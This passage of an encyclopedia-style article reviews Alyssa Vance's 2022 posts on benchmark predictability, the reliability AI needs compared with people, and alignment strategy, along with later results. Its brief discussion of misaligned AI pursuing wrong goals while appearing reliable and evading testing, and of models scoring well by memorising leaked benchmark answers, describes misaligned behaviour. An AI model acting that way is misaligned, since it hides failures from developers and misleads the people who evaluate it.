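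Small changes in method could also change the trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one group's experiments and improved cleanly in another's, although both groups used some of the same training data. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models seemed to show no trend, but only because their losses were too similar. The trend appeared in the other group's models, which covered a wider range of losses. Gwern made a similar objection to Vance's test, that little can be learned from models too close together in scale. Lourie and colleagues concluded that researchers should establish that a task scales predictably before relying on its trend, and they left open the possibility that better methods would make more tasks predictable.

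Some later results have been more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) introduced a formula that predicts accuracy directly from the training budget, and reports that it works on several popular benchmarks. This undercuts Vance's view for those benchmarks, at least when one developer controls how all the models are trained. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that outside that setting, models built with similar amounts of computation can differ widely in ability, because developers train them further in different ways after their initial training. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes the record of scaling laws for tasks as mixed. The review says that predicting from loss helps, and that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stays the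 same. Both 2026 papers support a moderate version of Vance's view, in which task scores are much less predictable than loss.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) is the most direct challenge to Vance, because its method uses a task's own past scores. It trains a neural network on the histories of publicly available models to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, and it also worked on tasks and model families absent from its training data.

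The researchers argue that no single kind of curve fits every task, since some scores rise steadily, some level off and some fall. But they found that past scores help forecast later ones when a program can learn from many such histories. Vance had only one earlier gain per task, from models much further apart. An average error of 2 points is also easier to get over a short stretch of training, when scores have less time to change, than over a jump like the one from the 7.1B model to Gopher.

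### Averages over many tasks

Averages are easier to forecast because surprises on different tasks partly cancel out. Suppose the unpredictable part of each task's gain has a standard deviation of 20 points, and the surprises on 60 tasks are independent. The unpredictable part of the average gain then has a standard deviation of 20/√60, or about 2.6 points. So Vance's result is compatible with the steady rise in PaLM's average score. Surprises cancel less if something affects all the tasks at once, such as a better training method.

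Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Simpler averages have also been fairly regular. According to Epoch AI's 2023 essay, Owen found that average scores on BIG-bench and MMLU both improved smoothly with scale.

A scaling law predicts what a given amount of computation will achieve. A trend over time is less reliable in one respect, because a forecast for a particular date also depends on how much developers will spend and how quickly their methods will improve.

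An accurate forecast of the index would not be enough to predict progress on a single benchmark. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems. The best model scored about 5% on it when it launched in July 2025. To predict the best score a year later, a forecaster would have needed to know both how far the index would rise and how large a rise it takes to solve problems that hard.

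### How forecasters used Vance's post

In its 2023 essay, Epoch AI calls the claim that AI performance is inherently unpredictable overstated, and links to *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, apparently as an example of that claim. It cites Owen's results and also argues that sudden jumps are most common on narrow tasks, especially those where a model either finds the right procedure or fails completely. Most economically valuable work combines many abilities, so progress in automating it should look more like a smooth average.

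That argument is strongest when an AI system that is weak at one part of a job can still do the rest. If a job has ten essential parts and AI can do only nine, a high average is misleading. The essay similarly warns that a shortage of training data for a few essential tasks could delay widespread automation.

Grilo and Holm (2022), in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, made more limited use of Vance's work. They looked for weaknesses in a 2021 forecast by Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who gave AI powerful enough to transform the world a roughly 50% chance of arriving by 2060. They asked whether developments since 2021 might have changed his mind, and cited as examples the surprising new systems listed in the first paragraph of a post that appears to be Vance's. They did not use the correlation, and they found Karnofsky's forecast reasonable.

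## Worst-case reliability and Vance's views on AI risk

A month after the predictability post, Vance argued in *Humans are very reliable agents* (LessWrong, 16 June 2022) that a model can have a very high average benchmark score and still fail too often for some jobs. Vance used this to explain why self-driving cars had progressed so slowly while AI for text and images improved so fast. Google had worked on driverless cars for thirteen years and still had not deployed them at large scale.

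### The argument

Vance thought the main reason was that researchers score models on average performance, whereas a self-driving car has to match people's worst-case reliability, or how rarely they fail disastrously. One example was MNIST, an easy test of reading handwritten digits, on which the best models get about 99.9% of the 10,000 test images right. The test is too small to measure much higher reliability, because a model that fails once in a million images and one that fails once in a billion would probably both get a perfect score.

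Gwern objected that 99.9% accuracy on MNIST is "pretty much 100%", since many of the remaining images are ambiguous or mislabeled. Vance replied that 99.9% is as good as perfect for some tasks but nowhere near good enough for others, such as operating heavy machinery. Researchers had designed most models, datasets and tests with the easier kind of task in mind.

To show how reliable people are, Vance estimated how often drivers make a fatal error. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal error in 10 billion decisions. Vance cited Redwood Research, an AI safety organization whose text models had reached about 99.997% reliability. That is one failure in about 33,000, so the drivers' failure rate is about 300,000 times lower. Vance wrote that each additional "nine" of reliability (from 99.9% to 99.99%, for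 example) typically takes another unit of engineering effort. On that view, AI developers needed about five more units to match drivers.

Vance, who had worked on AI for the drive-through at McDonald's, also estimated how often the company's employees shout racial slurs at customers. McDonald's serves about 70 million people a day, or 25 billion a year. Vance assumed that the press runs about one story a year about such an incident, and that it reports one incident in ten. That makes ten incidents a year, or one per 2.5 billion customers. The drive-through's language model was not allowed to generate any text, and people had to approve in advance everything it could say.

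Three of the percentages in the post have one nine too many:

| Activity | Estimated failure rate | Vance's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1 in 10 billion decisions | 99.999999999% | 99.99999999% |
| Commercial flying | 1 in 1 billion chances to crash | 99.99999999% | 99.9999999% |
| Shooting, military | 1 in 100 million rounds | 99.9999999% | 99.999999% |
| Shooting, civilian | 1 in 20 million rounds | 99.999995% | the same |
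| Cosmetic surgery | 1 in 60 million chances to kill the patient | 99.999998% | the same |
| McDonald's service | 1 in 2.5 billion customers | 99.99999996% | the same |

These slips do not affect the argument, which depends on the failure rates. Vance called the numbers rough and expected people to be many orders of magnitude more reliable however one did the math. For driving, the gap would remain large even with one decision per mile instead of 100. Drivers would then make one fatal error in 100 million decisions, a failure rate still 3,000 times lower than that of Redwood's models.

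### Where human reliability comes from

Several commenters thought the estimate gave drivers too much credit, because it treats each death as the result of a single wrong decision. One pointed out that drivers make far more than 100 decisions per mile and can correct most of the bad ones with another decision.

If drivers make a serious mistake every 1,000 miles, or once in 100,000 decisions, and one in 100,000 of those mistakes kills someone, there is still one death per 100 million miles. But the drivers' reliability per decision is then 99.999%, and the failure rate of Redwood's models is only three times theirs. The remaining factor of 100,000 in the drivers' safety record comes from whatever keeps mistakes from becoming deaths.

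Some of that is the driver noticing the mistake and braking. Commenters also credited the engineers who design roads and vehicles. One wrote that in tests, people steered more precisely with joysticks than with steering wheels but crashed more, because it was easier to make an extreme input by accident. Another pointed to institutions, which add safeguards so that one person's slip does not cause a disaster. A third attributed the large drop in surgery's death rate to better tools, procedures and training.

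One reply to that last comment was that it doesn't matter whether the reliability is inherent in people. If surgeons are reliable only with modern training and procedures, and an AI system can't use these, hospitals still shouldn't replace the surgeons with it. That seems right, and it preserves Vance's point about which jobs AI could take over in 2022. But the original objection does change the engineering problem, because developers may not need a model that makes only one bad decision in 10 billion if they can build a system that catches its own mistakes in time.

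Vance also compared two different abilities, recognizing images and driving safely. One commenter guessed that people are already worse than deep learning systems at identifying images seen for less than a second. Drivers stay alive because they slow down when they see something they don't understand. The commenter thought that a digit-reading model could likewise reach six or seven nines of reliability if it could answer "I don't know" for the most confusing 0.2% of images.

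Another commenter doubted that anyone knew how to do this. The first commenter suggested calibrating the model, so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and having it abstain whenever it is less than 90% confident. The second accepted this for digits but not for more complicated tasks. Even for digits, 90% is probably too lenient. A calibrated model is wrong about one time in ten when it is 90% confident, so a few such answers would keep it from reaching six nines.

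Redwood's result already relied on a form of abstention. As Ziegler and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), one model continued stories and a second rejected any continuation that might describe an injury. The rejections made the system much more reliable. Rejecting a paragraph does little harm, but a car in traffic can't always stop safely.

### Deliberate harm

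Gwern also objected that guns look safe only if one leaves out suicides and homicides. Passengers die in a plane crash whether the pilot deliberately flew into a mountain or ice on the wings brought the plane down.

Vance answered that intentional murder is analogous to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues the wrong goals, rather than to error. They were willing to count impulsive suicides as errors, but argued that people have an enormous number of opportunities to make this error. Vance assumed that one person in 20,000 dies this way each year, that people face the choice once every waking minute, and that 40% of them have the means at hand. These assumptions give one death in about 3 billion decisions.

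Another commenter replied that people do not make this decision every minute. The objection is serious because counting one decision a day would change the estimate to one in 3 million. The commenter added that an AI could easily avoid shooting itself by sitting still. Vance's figures for pilots are more convincing because they don't require counting decisions. Wikipedia listed eight pilot suicides on commercial flights in fifty years, out of about a billion flights.

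### Driverless taxis and AI agents since 2022

Vance's description of self-driving cars as stuck in testing is out of date. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat and had about 2,000 vehicles in its commercial fleet by August 2025.

Waymo's safety record is also good. Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. At Vance's rate of one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over that distance. The data are therefore strong evidence about injuries but very weak evidence about deaths, which Vance used to measure reliability.

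Some of Vance's commenters thought average human drivers were too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Others answered that the average is the right standard if driverless cars replace all human drivers, and that cheap robotaxis might replace drunk drivers in particular.

Waymo has not matched human drivers in the open environment Vance had in mind. It chooses the streets its cars use and maps them in detail. A car that can't tell which lane to take can stop and ask a remote worker. This supports the commenters who thought a system could become much safer by abstaining when unsure, at least if someone is available to help.

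Vance's remark about nines has also held up. Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that every nine takes the same amount of work. He guessed that his team had added two or three nines in five years. He said self-driving was still nowhere near done, and that he would consider it done when it was used at such a scale that people no longer needed licenses.

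The McDonald's example has turned out differently, because companies now routinely let chatbots write their own replies to the public. Chatbots may still offend people more often than McDonald's staff do, but many companies seem willing to accept a lower standard when a bad reply is embarrassing rather than deadly.

AI agents have become much better at whole jobs, but they are not yet dependable. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, set to high effort, succeeded on 41.3%.

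Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% about a year after the best agent at the time scored 2.5%, but it still fell short on most projects. The index is also an average of the kind Vance criticized. A dull logo and a deleted customer database would each count as one failed project, so an employer can't tell from a higher score how often an agent will do something disastrous.

### Commercial pressure and catastrophic failure

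At the end of the reliability post, Vance found some reason for optimism about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Companies can't sell AI for dangerous jobs until they have better limits on its worst behavior, so they will have to work on part of the safety problem for economic reasons.

But Vance also worried that ordinary engineering might produce systems that appear safe and almost always are, yet fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated. These rare failures matter because much of the risk from AI comes from a small number of very bad outcomes.

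Testing might not find such failures. If a system passes a million independent tests without failing, its failure rate is probably below three in a million, but only in conditions like those of the tests. Waymo can make up for this limitation by starting on easier streets and learning from minor crashes. That approach would not work if the first failure were a catastrophe.

Vance's own distinction between error and misalignment suggests a further limit to what commercial pressure can do. Companies find errors because things go wrong and customers complain. But an AI system with the wrong goals might do its everyday work reliably, leaving its developers few failures to learn from.

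### Technical and political ability

Vance discussed strategy in EA Forum comments, posted as AlyssaVance, in response to Andrew Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). Critch, an AI researcher, argued against the idea that the first developer of a safe and very capable AI should use it to shut down all other such projects by force. He thought planning to do this would make a company's staff distrustful and its competitors afraid, and that both would then take more risks. He preferred that companies show influential outsiders what AI can do, so that the outsiders would help with regulation.

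Vance saw a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which a group with less of one needs more of the other. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence alone in a basement would need no political ability, and someone who had taken over the world would need no technical ability. Vance found neither case plausible and thought a realistic plan needs some of both. Critch liked this framing because other people had been presenting the two as alternatives.

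Another commenter defended the people Critch was criticizing, arguing that they expect to be unable to persuade the United Nations or anyone else to act, so telling them that regulation is humanity's job doesn't give them a plan. Vance's framing has the same problem. It implies that a group with little political ability needs extraordinary technical ability, but it doesn't address what the group should do if it has neither.

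Vance also advised developers to make potentially dangerous AI systems no more powerful than the job requires, just as a phone app should have as few permissions as practical. Weaker and less general systems are easier to align and test. For example, a developer could remove computer code from the training data of a model like GPT-3. The advice is sensible for a single developer, but it doesn't stop a competitor from building something stronger. Critch agreed with the advocates of forcible shutdown that an unsafe project elsewhere could still cause human extinction, which is why restraint also requires political ability.

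For a similar reason, Vance doubted that any one advance would "solve the problem" of alignment. They expected almost any technique to fail on a powerful enough AI, just as someone who tries hard enough can hack any system. A technique could still make a somewhat more powerful AI safer to run. Vance thought that better interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would help people understand smaller systems but would not help much with a vastly superhuman one.

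Vance favored experiment over theory as the way to make such advances. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, had written on LessWrong that most of the technical work still needed to prevent an AI takeover would be empirical. Replying as alyssavance, Vance was surprised that so many readers disagreed. Vance thought that even if the field needed theory most in 2022, this would probably change as AI developed. They compared the field to optics, where most of the work came after 1800, and to computer science, where most came after 1970.

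One commenter who disagreed answered that the previous five years of empirical alignment research had mostly made AI more capable, with almost no progress on alignment. The commenter was more open to the idea that there would be a lot of empirical work in the long run, so the disagreement was mainly about what was useful in 2022. In another comment, Vance named Redwood and Anthropic as the leading alignment organizations and described the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its theoretical work, as being in a technical rut.

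Vance thought a shock like COVID-19 or the release of GPT-3 would not make political leaders any smarter, but it might change their priorities, and people who had prepared in advance could then get things done. For example, someone who already knew the regulators and had factories and trial designs ready could have got a COVID vaccine approved faster. Vance also had the personal impression that many software engineers instinctively saw AI as dangerous after hearing about PaLM or the image generator DALL-E. Another commenter asked what about those systems had convinced people.

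Vance also objected to Critch's phrase "legitimate global regulatory efforts". Vance agreed that people would be angry if a private lab tried to stop everyone else from building AI, but thought "legitimate" blurred separate claims, like confusing whether a COVID test works with whether regulators have approved it. Critch called this his favorite feedback on the post and removed the word.

### Opting out of AI training

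A week after the reliability post, on 23 June 2022, Vance published *AI Training Should Allow Opt-Out* on LessWrong. An opt-out lets people who post material online stop AI developers from training on it.

The European Union has since adopted a version of this for copyright. *AI Training vs Copyright* (2026), by the law firm CMS, reports that the EU's AI Act requires model providers to identify and respect rightsholders' opt-outs. In January 2026, the European Commission was still consulting on the technical standards for doing so.

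Keeping material out of AI training data is technically difficult. *Keeping content out of AI training datasets*, a later LessWrong post, describes the usual method, a file called robots.txt that lists which parts of a website automated programs should not access. Compliance is voluntary, and site owners have to block each company's program separately, often after it has already read the site. The file also gives no protection if someone copies the material to another site.

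A different method is to put a unique string of characters, called a canary, in the material so that developers can find and remove every document containing it from their training data. BIG-bench, the source of many of the scores in Vance's May 2022 test, has one. The post reports that versions of Claude and GPT-4 had nevertheless learned the string, so their developers evidently had not removed every such document. If the training data also included the questions, a model could score well on BIG-bench by remembering the answers.
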